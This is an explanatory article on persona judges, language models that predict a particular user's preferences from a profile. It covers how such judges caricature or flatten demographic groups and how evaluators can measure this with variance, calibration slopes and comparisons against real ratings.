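# Caricature and lost variety when language models judge on behalf of a user persona

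## What a persona judge is and the two ways it distorts people

Developers of AI systems need to know which responses people prefer, and they often use a language model to predict this instead of asking people. A persona judge is a language model that is given a description of one user, called a persona, and predicts which of two responses that user would choose or what rating the user would give.

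Suppose the user is a 62-year-old retired nurse in Ohio, married, Catholic, with a college degree. She has asked a chatbot whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. Response A sets out the arguments on each side without taking a position. Response B summarises the same arguments more briefly, then supports allowing it, with safeguards. The judge receives her profile, her question and both responses, and must choose the response she would prefer. It might pick A, because Catholics as a group are more likely to oppose assisted dying. But she might prefer B because of something the profile leaves out, such as an impatience with noncommittal answers that she developed over thirty years on hospital wards.

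### From a profile to a win rate

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator first assembles the persona. For PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and scored the replies, the paper builds each persona from nine facts: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion.

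Other personas include evidence about the person, either alongside labels or in place of them. The judge prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) combines the user's self-description with responses the user preferred earlier, and the one in *EpiPersona* (2026) lists the user's past choices between pairs of responses. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds people's spoken explanations of their choices. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the profile with a chat history before asking a model to answer survey questions as the user.

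Dong and colleagues' prompt template begins with an instruction to select the response "the user would most likely prefer", followed by the profile, the question and the two responses. The judge answers with a letter and a certainty from 1 to 100, and one variant also allows a tie. Language models can favour a response because of its position, so the evaluator shuffles the order. Models can also favour their own writing, so Dong and colleagues drop any response the judge model wrote.

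The evaluator repeats this over many users and questions and averages the verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's response beats another's. A common convention counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A system with 540 wins and 40 ties in 1,000 comparisons has a win rate of 56%. The judge can also rate responses one at a time. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) calls these scores "persona ratings", and the simplest estimate of a system's quality is their average. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a thousand comparisons, but mistakes that consistently favor one system do not, however many comparisons the evaluator adds.

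### Why evaluators use persona judges

An evaluator could instead ask the nurse. Dong and colleagues treat first-person ratings, given by the user for whom a response was meant, as the gold standard. But collecting them is slow and expensive, and each new version of a system writes new responses that nobody has rated yet. The people an evaluator can recruit may also differ from the system's users. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women, while crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population. Some evaluators fall back on third-person ratings, in which strangers read the same thin profile as the judge and guess what the user would want.

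A cheaper alternative is a single generic judge with no persona. He et al. object that such judges reproduce the consensus of a crowd, even though disagreement between people is often meaningful rather than noise. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer response A and 40 prefer B. A generic judge that always picks A is wrong about 40 people. Worse, it penalises a system that adapts to its users, because sending A to the 60 and B to the 40 would score lower than sending A to everybody.

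*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) points out that a judge can agree with the pooled ratings and still diverge from every group in the pool. If one group rates a joke 1 for offensiveness and another rates it 5, the average of 3 matches neither group's rating. Persona judges are meant to fix this, but how reliably they predict a given person's choice needs testing.

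### Caricature, flattening, misportrayal and individuation

**Caricature** exaggerates what distinguishes a group, so that predicted differences between groups are larger than the real ones. If 60% of Catholics and 50% of other users preferred response A, a judge that predicted 90% and 50% would be caricaturing Catholics. The term comes from work on free text. In an example from *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a model asked about computers and electronics writes about identity when answering as "a nonbinary person" but stays on topic when answering as "a person".

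Cheng and colleagues' definition of caricature has two conditions. The simulated answers must be distinguishable from the model's default answers, and they must exaggerate the persona's defining traits. Meeting only the first condition is not a fault, since groups do differ on some questions. Cheng and colleagues call the first condition "individuation", but most of the literature on simulated people uses that word differently, so "differentiability" is a safer name.

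**Flattening** means that a judge's predictions for the members of a group vary less than the members' real answers. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes models that, when speaking as non-binary people, repeatedly bring up the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, although non-binary people differ in which pronouns they use. A flattening judge pulls its predictions toward the group centroid, the typical set of answers for the group, which Zhong and colleagues compute by taking the median human answer to each question. The extreme case is modal prediction, which gives every member the answer that the judge rates most common in the group. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, and even correct, when the persona omits what distinguishes one member from another.

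**Misportrayal** occurs when the judge's simulated answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked a model for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, and its answer began, "I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". They trace the problem to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text names an identity, the writer may well not share it.

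**Individuation**, the intended remedy in persona judging, means using evidence about a particular person so that predictions differ between people with the same demographics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given a rich record of each person might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

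These faults differ from rewarding flattery, which means favouring responses that praise the user or echo her views. A judge with these faults is wrong about what the user prefers, whatever the responses say.

### Why caricature and flattening are separate faults

A judge can commit either fault without the other, though stereotyping suggests both at once ("they are all like that, and nothing like us"). In the invented ratings below, five people in each of two groups score the same response out of ten.

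| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap between averages | Variance within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Caricature only | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Flattening only | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues compute two ratios. The first is the spread of the model's answers within a group divided by the spread of the human answers, and a value below 1 indicates flattening. The second is the distance between the model's versions of two groups divided by the distance between the real groups, and a value above 1 indicates caricature.

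An evaluator who looks only at pooled figures can miss both faults. Across all ten people in the table, the real ratings and the predictions in the last row both have an average of 5.5 and a variance of 2.25, because the exaggerated gap adds exactly as much variance as the flattening removes. Measuring the gap in standard deviations, as social scientists often do, can also mislead. Flattening shrinks the standard deviation, so the gap looks too large even where the judge has it exactly right.

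Groups can also differ in spread alone. Occhipinti and colleagues illustrate this with one Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The two averages are identical. The men all chose the second or third point, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. A judge that predicted the average for all eight would invent no difference between men and women, and would lose the only one there was. (Eight raters are of course no guide to men and women in general.)

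### How the evaluator gets an answer out of the model

Some of the distortion may come from the model and some from how the evaluator reads the model's output. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as the chatbots most people use, is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Occhipinti and colleagues run both versions of the same model as judges, so they can attribute differences between the two to the further training.

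Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson identify one cause of flattening as cross-entropy, the objective that models minimise when they learn from text. It penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. They argue that this rewards the likelier output and so erases minorities within a group. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. If 70% of a group says yes and 30% says no, a model that gives "yes" probability p has an expected penalty of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A model that fully minimised the penalty would therefore keep the minority at its true size. Flattening then has to come from an imperfect fit, from later training, or from how the evaluator uses the probabilities.

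Before a model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An evaluator can read these numbers directly. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no verdicts, and for a choice between A and B it becomes:

p(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

Here q(A) and q(B) are the probabilities of the tokens that express each verdict. If the model puts 0.54 on A, 0.36 on B and 0.10 on everything else, p(A) is 0.6. Alternatively, the model can write its verdict and we keep only the letter, which is either sampled from the probabilities or the most likely option. Both methods replace the 0.6 with a single letter. For ratings, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, draw the same contrast between taking the most likely score and averaging all the scores, weighted by their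 probabilities.

Reading probabilities can also mislead. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) note in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that a judge may not open with a verdict, or may open with one letter and then choose the other after reasoning. The formula returns a number even then. The practice is still common. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used automatic benchmark, computes its main win rate from the probabilities of a single token.

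The choice of readout can create both distortions by itself. Suppose a judge is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out as predicted. In one group 60% of people prefer A, in another 40% do, and the judge knows only which group each person belongs to. It gives A a probability of 0.6 for each member of the first group and 0.4 for each member of the second. An evaluator who keeps only the likeliest answer records A for everyone in the first group and B for everyone in the second. This widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100 and removes all disagreement within each group. Sampling answers from the judge's probabilities would restore the 60–40 splits on average, but it would assign the minority answers to people at random and match each person's choice only 52% of the time. The likeliest answer matches it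 60% of the time, so an evaluator who chooses between the two methods by accuracy will choose the one that distorts the groups more.

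## How much variety a correct judge's predictions should have

An evaluator might want a persona judge to guess what one person will choose, to say how probable each choice is for that person, or to reproduce the mix of answers in a group. These tasks need different outputs, so a judge can do one perfectly and fail at another, and the same predictions may have too little variety for one task and too much for another.

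### Guessing, giving a probability and simulating

Suppose 60 of every 100 people who fit the retired nurse's profile would prefer response A, which takes no position on assisted dying. If the task is to guess each person's choice, the judge should answer A all 100 times. If the task is to give a calibrated probability, the judge should answer 0.6 all 100 times. If the task is to simulate the group, the judge should answer A 60 times and B 40 times. The judge has the same information in each case.

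*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of simulation: emulation, in which a model answers as one person after another and the evaluator adds up the answers, and estimation, in which the model states the group's distribution directly. The study compared three base models with their further-trained counterparts on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the survey's. In the largest pair, the base model was better at emulation (an error of 0.27 against 0.43) and the further-trained model was better at estimation (0.19 against 0.22). Base models were also better at emulation in the smaller pairs, but in one of those pairs the base model was slightly better at estimation too.

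A single model can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick between two options so that A came up 70% of the time. It picked A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

Simulated answers can match a group's distribution perfectly and still contain no information about its individual members. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly reassigning the simulated answers among people would leave the distribution unchanged. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, did this with real predictions, after subtracting each question's average human answer so that only differences between people counted. The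 squared correlation between predicted and real answers was 4.4% when each prediction was matched to the right person, and never more than 0.04% in 10,000 reshuffles. Conversely, predictions that are two points too high for everybody get the distribution wrong but still rank people correctly.

### The 60/40 example

The table returns to the earlier example of two equal-sized groups, where 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A. The judge knows only which group each person is in. A choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0. The table compares three outputs the judge could give based on the same correct knowledge.

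| | Choices matched | Share preferring A in each group | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | – | 60% and 40% | 0.5 | – |
| Likeliest answer | 60% | 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Sampled answer | 52% | 60% and 40% | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Probability | 60% if rounded | 60% and 40% | 0.1 | 0.24 |

Predicting the most likely answer (the modal prediction) matches more individual choices than sampling does, but sampling gets the share of each answer right. In the first group, which splits 60–40, sampling matches only 52% of choices because the sampled answer and the real one are both A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Sampling loses no accuracy in an evenly split group and loses the most in a group split 75–25, where it matches 62.5% of choices and the modal prediction matches 75%.

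Predicting a probability avoids this trade-off. An evaluator can round it to get the best guess, or average it over the group to get the correct share. The evaluator can't recover the share from best guesses alone, because they can all be A whether the group is split 60–40 or 95–5. For a choice between two responses, a calibrated probability serves all three tasks. For ratings on a scale, the evaluator needs a probability for each possible rating, since many different distributions have the same average. Modal predictions can also overstate one system's lead in a win rate, because a win rate is a share of people.

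Sampling restores the right split only if the judge's probabilities are right, and in instruction-tuned models they often aren't. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o demographic personas and public-opinion questions, and repeated each combination 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time. Raising the temperature setting evens out the probabilities before sampling, but in some of their artificial tests the model favoured one option so strongly that recovering a 70–30 split would have taken a temperature near 17, and the maximum was 2.

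In the table, the modal and sampled answers have the same standard deviation as the real choices. The probabilities have only a fifth of that standard deviation, yet they have the smallest error.

### Dividing the variance

The explanation is an identity called the law of total variance. Let Y be a person's real answer and X the persona given to the judge. Then:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

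E[Y|X] is the average answer among everyone who fits the persona, and Var(Y|X) is the variance of their answers. The total variance equals the variance between persona averages plus the average variance among people who share a persona.

The earlier example had two groups of five people, with real ratings running from 3 to 7 in one group and from 4 to 8 in the other. The variance within each group is 2. The group averages are 5 and 6, so the variance between them is 0.25. These add up to 2.25, the variance of all ten ratings.

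A judge that knows only the group should predict 5 for everyone in the first and 6 for everyone in the second. For any rule f(X) that turns a persona into a prediction, the expected squared error is:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The judge cannot reduce the first term on the right, which comes from differences that the persona leaves out. The second term is zero when the judge predicts the average for the persona, so this is the best available prediction. Its variance is Var(E[Y|X]), which is smaller than Var(Y) unless people who share a persona always agree. In the example, Var(E[Y|X]) is 0.25 and Var(Y) is 2.25.

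The best possible judge in this example gives identical predictions for all five members of a group, which looks like an extreme case of flattening. The predictions are sound as guesses about individuals but badly wrong as a simulation of the group, because they leave out all the variance in the second term of the law. Flattening in guesses about individuals is a fault when the persona contains evidence that distinguishes two people and the judge ignores it. Adding such evidence moves variance from the second term to the first, so a judge with a richer persona should vary its predictions more.

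(This holds for squared error. If the evaluator scores by absolute error, the best guess is the median, and if only exact matches count, it is the most common answer. Modal predictions can vary as much as people do, as the 60/40 table shows.)

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) estimated how much of the variance in people's answers a persona explains, using 14,000 respondents from a round of the European Social Survey that covered 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 statements about personal values. The researchers fitted a regression to some respondents and used it to predict how others answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, politics and religion. On average, the persona explained 19% of the variance and left 81% unexplained. A more flexible method that allowed attributes to interact made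 little difference.

They then gave the same personas to two language models. The variance due to persona equalled 62% of the variance in human answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini, about three times and two and a half times the human figure. The models' answers differed too much between people with different profiles and too little between people with the same profile.

Personas may explain even less when people judge pieces of text, which is closer to what a persona judge predicts. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites Hu and Collier's earlier finding that persona variables usually explain under 10% of the variance in such judgments.

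An evaluator who wants to simulate a group has to restore the missing variance, and rerunning the model doesn't supply enough of it. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain. They suggest estimating the average answer for a persona and then generating realistic deviations around it. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) instead proposes modelling the group's distribution first and then assigning answers from it to individual characters.

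### The right spread for a given correlation

An evaluator rarely knows E[Y|X], but can measure how well the judge's predictions correlate with real answers and use that correlation to work out how much the predictions should vary.

Call the prediction P. If the judge is calibrated, then among all the cases where it predicts a given value, the real answers average that value, so E[Y|P] = P. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and here it simplifies:

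Cov(Y, P) = Cov(E[Y|P], P) = Cov(P, P) = Var(P)

The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

r = Var(P) / (SD(Y) × SD(P)) = SD(P) / SD(Y)

and therefore:

SD(P) = r × SD(Y)

In the 60/40 example, the correlation between the judge's probabilities and people's choices is 0.2. The choices have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the probabilities should have a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and they do.

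Real systems also achieve a correlation of about 0.2. Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation across 164 outcomes was 0.20. Calibrated predictions with that correlation would have a fifth of the human standard deviation, or 4% of the human variance.

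The twins' answers did vary less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and Peng and colleagues treat this as a distortion. They propose the human standard deviation as a benchmark for progress: a set of twins that matches it has overcome the model's tendency to make people alike. That is a sensible target for simulating a population. For predicting individuals it is the wrong one. Suppose the predictions have the right average, and let s be their standard deviation as a fraction of the human one. Their squared error, as a fraction of the variance of human answers, is:

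1 − 2rs + s²

With r at 0.2, the error is lowest at s = 0.2, where it equals 0.96. Predicting the average for everybody (s = 0) gives an error of 1. Matching the human spread (s = 1) gives 1.6, so a judge that met the benchmark without learning anything more about people would make its predictions far worse. Whenever s is above 2r, the predictions are worse than if the judge had ignored the persona.

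Ahn and colleagues found that the twins' spread was typically 63% of the human spread, well above the 40% limit. Consistent with this, giving everyone the average answer to each question was more accurate than the twins (76.9 against 75.8 on a 100-point scale). However, that scale uses absolute error, and the twins also got some averages wrong.

They also examined the model after Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it on the participants' earlier answers. The spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but the predictions recovered less of the variance in individual people's deviations from the average answer to each question, 1.7% compared with 4.3% before. An evaluator who checked only the spread would have counted this as a large improvement.

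Even a judge that knew each person thoroughly should make predictions that vary less than people's actual answers, because people's answers change partly at random when they are asked again, and nobody can predict the random part. Ahn and colleagues used a dataset where the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer was stable. A judge that predicted all of the stable part and none of the rest would have a correlation of √0.61, or about 0.78, with people's actual deviations. Its predictions should then have 78% of the spread of human answers.

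### The calibration slope

The same reasoning leads to a test for exaggeration. Plot people's real answers against the judge's predictions and fit a straight line. The slope of the line, called the calibration slope, is:

slope = Cov(Y, P) / Var(P) = r × SD(Y) / SD(P)

The slope equals 1 for a calibrated judge. A slope below 1 means the predicted differences between people are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. If the slope is 0.5, for example, people whose predictions differ by two points really differ by one point on average. In the 60/40 example, predicting each group's most common answer puts the groups 100 percentage points apart when the real gap is 20, so the slope is 0.2.

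Medical researchers use the measure to check risk predictions. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four models for COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries and found that all had slopes below 1, the lowest at 0.37. The models predicted too little risk for low-risk patients and too much for high-risk patients.

Published figures give a rough estimate of the slope for simulated people. The twins' correlation was 0.20 in the main analysis and 0.23 in the best configuration, and dividing these by their relative spread of 0.63 gives a slope between 0.3 and 0.4. For the two models that Suchecki and Florès tested, the correlations with the matched person were 0.28 and 0.26, and the same calculation gives about 0.3 for each. These estimates are rough because they are ratios of averages over many different questions. They suggest that simulated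 people can vary less than real people and still differ from one another by about three times as much as the evidence justifies.

The calibration slope tests only part of calibration. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that, of 40 papers that used the slope, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. But a judge that rates every response two points too high can have a slope of exactly 1, so the evaluator also needs to compare the average prediction with the average answer. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the models' averages were off by 0.44 and 0.50 human standard deviations on a typical question. A judge that knows little can also have a slope of 1, for example if its predictions have a correlation of 0.05 with the human answers and a twentieth of their spread.

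The slope also depends on which variable is regressed on which. Suchecki and Florès regress the model's answers on the average human answer for each persona, so a slope above 1 indicates exaggeration. GPT-5-mini's slope is 0.91, which looks like slight understatement. This slope measures how strongly the model's answers follow real differences between personas, and spurious differences in those answers don't lower it. Regressing people's answers on the predictions gives a slope that spurious differences do lower, which is why the same model gets about 0.3.

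A single slope fitted to everyone can hide whether a judge exaggerates differences between groups or within them. In the earlier example of two groups of five, whose real averages are 5 and 6, a judge might predict one point too low for everyone in the first group and one point too high for everyone in the second. The slope across all ten people would be 0.65. Within each group it would be 1, because the judge predicts the differences between members correctly. Between the two averages it would be a third, because the judge predicts a gap of three points where the real gap is one. To look for caricature, the evaluator should fit the line to group averages.

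The slope tests predictions, and it is misleading when applied to simulated answers. In the 60/40 example, sampling reproduces the split of answers in both groups, but the sampled answers have a slope of only 0.04 because chance decides which member gets which answer. An evaluator who has only sampled answers can ask the judge about each person many times and compute the slope from each person's average.

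| Task | Right output | Right measure |
|---|---|---|
| Guess one person's choice | The likeliest answer | Share of choices matched, compared with giving everyone the most common answer |
| Give a calibrated probability for that person | The probability itself, with a spread of r × SD(Y) | Squared error, a calibration slope near 1, and an average prediction equal to the average answer |
| Reproduce the spread of a group's answers | The whole distribution, either stated or sampled | Distance between the predicted and real distributions |

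## Testing for exaggerated differences between groups

To test whether a persona judge caricatures two groups, an evaluator needs to know how much the groups actually differ, which can be measured from ratings by members of both. Comparable human data is harder to find when the judge writes free text, such as an explanation of its choice. CoMPosT, the first measure of caricature in simulated people, uses no human data.

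### CoMPosT: a test for free text

Cheng and colleagues compare three sets of texts by the same model. Suppose the persona is a nonbinary person and the topic is how to read guitar music. For the first set, they request a forum comment on that topic by a nonbinary person. For the default-persona set, they request a comment on the same topic by "a person", which shows how the model ordinarily treats the topic. For the default-topic set, they request a comment by a nonbinary person without naming a topic, which shows what the model associates with the persona. They generated 100 texts from each prompt with GPT-4.

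The first step tests differentiability. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier learns to tell the full-prompt set from the default-persona set using 80% of the texts, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% is the score. Accuracy near 50% means the persona made no detectable difference, so the texts can't be a caricature.

The second step measures exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues list the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic set than in the default-persona set, and the words for which the reverse is true. They average the embeddings of each list and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is a direction called the persona-topic axis. A text's cosine similarity to this axis is higher the more the text leans toward the persona and away from the topic. If c is the average similarity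 for a set of texts, then:

exaggeration = (c(full prompt) − c(default persona)) / (c(default topic) − c(default persona))

A score of 0 means the texts resemble an unspecified person's comments on the topic, and a score of 1 means they resemble the persona's comments on no particular topic. If the three similarities were 0.1 for the full prompt, −0.2 for the default persona and 0.3 for the default topic, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

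Cheng and colleagues tried 15 personas, including the neutral "person", in a forum setting and an interview setting. The differentiability test ruled out very little. In the interviews, average accuracy was above 95% for every persona, and in the forum, only "man" and "woman" were hard to tell from the default. The exaggeration scores varied more. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest averages. In the interviews, the 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five.

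Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most caricature. When the researchers tested health topics at five levels of detail, caricature scores fell as the topics became more specific. In the guitar example, which illustrates a high score, GPT-4 praised a guide for its clear explanations when writing as a man, but when writing as a nonbinary person it said little about reading music and a lot about self-expression and acceptance.

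The main weakness is that every text in the comparison comes from the model. Real nonbinary guitarists may also mention gender more often than other guitarists do, and the score can't show whether GPT-4 overstates this. The score can also miss stereotypes that don't displace the topic. When GPT-4 wrote a forum post as a woman, with no set topic, it wrote about how much she liked her new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had one of the lower scores. For a persona judge, I expect the method to be most useful as a quick check on written explanations, to pick out personas that need testing against real people.

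### Comparing a judge's ratings with a group's own

Occhipinti and colleagues tested model judges against 43,402 real ratings, which 971 people had given to 7,210 texts. The paper reports that total, but its counts for the separate tasks add up to 47,740. The raters had scored how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, each on a five-point scale. The judges were 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They included 11 base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and one more instruction-tuned model.

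Each judge rated every text once without a profile and once with each of the profiles that fitted people who had rated it. A profile was a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", and it gave one or two facts out of gender, age, race and education. The researchers read the judge's probabilities for the five options, with and without the profile, and compared them with the ratings from the group that the profile named. Their measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. On a five-point scale:

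EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

s = 1 − EMD / 4

P₁ is the probability the judge gives to the lowest point on the scale, P₂ is the probability it gives to the lowest two points combined, and so on. The Q values are the same running totals for the group's ratings. The similarity score s is 1 when the two distributions match perfectly and 0 when they sit at opposite ends of the scale. Δs is the change in s when the profile is added, and a positive value means the profile brought the judge closer to the group.

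One example is the Reddit comment mentioned earlier, which four men and four women rated. It criticises laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. The judge is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
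| Judge as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Judge without a profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

With the man profile, the judge's running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The absolute differences add up to 0.35, so s is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without a profile it is 0.76, so Δs is about 0.15. With the woman profile, s rises from 0.64 to 0.67.

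Each profile therefore brought the judge closer to the group it named, but together they also created a difference between men and women that isn't in the groups' own ratings. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the men and the women both average 0.375, while the judge averages 0.36 as a man and 0.05 as a woman. Δs can therefore be positive even when the caricature is severe, so an evaluator who wants to detect caricature has to look at the average ratings as well.

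### Real gaps and predicted gaps

Occhipinti and colleagues make this comparison too. For each group, they calculate how far its average rating is from the average of all raters and how far the profile moves the judge's average. If the profile worked as intended, the two numbers would be about equal.

Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, and the Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned judges by 0.080. On the original five-point scale, the annotators' ratings were 0.21 points above average, and the profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.32 points, about 50% more. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost exactly average (0.003 above), but the woman profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 below average on politeness, but the Asian profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.029.

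These three cases look like an exaggerated difference, an invented one and a reversed one. The reversal is less clear than it seems, because the shift is measured from the judge's rating without a profile, which may be wrong for everybody. Judges without a profile gave emails an average politeness of 0.38, while people gave them 0.58. Almost any profile raised the judges' ratings, and the White profile raised them by 0.051.

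Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes the part they share and leaves the gap that the judge predicts between the two groups. The table shows the results for the study's figures, which are approximate because the groups did not all rate the same texts.

| Task and groups | Real gap | Instruction-tuned judges | Base judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
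| Offensiveness: Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness: women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Politeness: Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Politeness: Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Politeness: women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Intimacy: Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
| Intimacy: Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.008 |
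| Intimacy: women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 | +0.008 |

On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned judges exaggerate all three gaps, and the gap they predict between women and men barely exists in the human ratings. On politeness, the reversal for Asian annotators disappears, and the judges predict nearly the right gap between them and White annotators. But Black annotators found the emails more polite than White annotators did, and the judges predict the opposite. On intimacy, the judges get one gap about right, halve another and reverse the third. So this study supports the charge of caricature on one task out of three. On the other two, the judges often get the differences between groups wrong in other ways.

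### Who gains and who loses from a profile

Adding a profile brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups it named, with an average Δs of 0.014. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. Their average change was near zero, but the effect differed by group. The profile moved them closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, and further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest drop was for Black annotators, with a Δs of −0.033 across the three tasks and −0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, Δs on offensiveness was −0.087. Base models, on average, moved closer to all of these groups.

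The instruction-tuned models were still better judges than the base models. Without a profile, they scored 0.077 higher on s, far more than the base models gained from the profiles. Among the instruction-tuned judges, larger models also matched people's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.85 between s and the logarithm of model size. But larger models were no better at using the profile, as size had no relationship with Δs (a correlation of 0.016 across all 23 models).

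The score s has a weakness that could have produced some of these results. A prediction spread over the whole scale overlaps with almost any set of ratings, so it can score fairly well without containing any information about the group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models do spread their predictions this way. Normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is equal across all five, averaged 0.919 for base models and 0.274 for instruction-tuned ones.

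They therefore repeated the analysis with a measure that ignores spread, counting a judge as correct only when its most likely option was also the group's most common rating. The base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032, while that of the instruction-tuned models stayed near zero. The effect kept the same direction in 14 of 16 groups.

The size of the gaps between groups also depends partly on how many people rated each text, because a group with five raters per text covers more of the scale than a group with one and is easier to match. To check this, the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text and repeated the draw 20 times. They tested judges without a profile, most of which had matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. That advantage shrank considerably in the base models and reversed in a few cases. It also shrank in the instruction-tuned models,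 but all of them still matched White annotators best.

When the prompt had the judge state the profile in the first person in an interview ("I am White"), Δs fell by a further 0.020 on average for instruction-tuned models and became negative for all 16 groups. For base models, Δs barely changed.

These results have several limits. Each text had about six ratings, and often only one came from a Black rater or only one from an Asian rater. Only 251 people rated offensiveness, so the real deviation of 0.052 for Black annotators is uncertain. All three tasks were in English, and all the judges were open-weight models. The raters were also judging other people's tweets, comments and emails, whereas a persona judge predicts what a user thinks of a response written for that user.

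### Running the test on a persona judge

An evaluator can adapt the procedure to choices between two responses by replacing the average rating with the share of people who prefer response A. The evaluator collects choices from members of both groups on the same pairs of responses, gives the judge each person's profile, averages the judge's probabilities for A within each group, and compares the predicted gap with the real one in both sign and size. Reporting the difference between the gaps is safer than reporting their ratio, because the ratio becomes meaningless when the real gap is close to zero.

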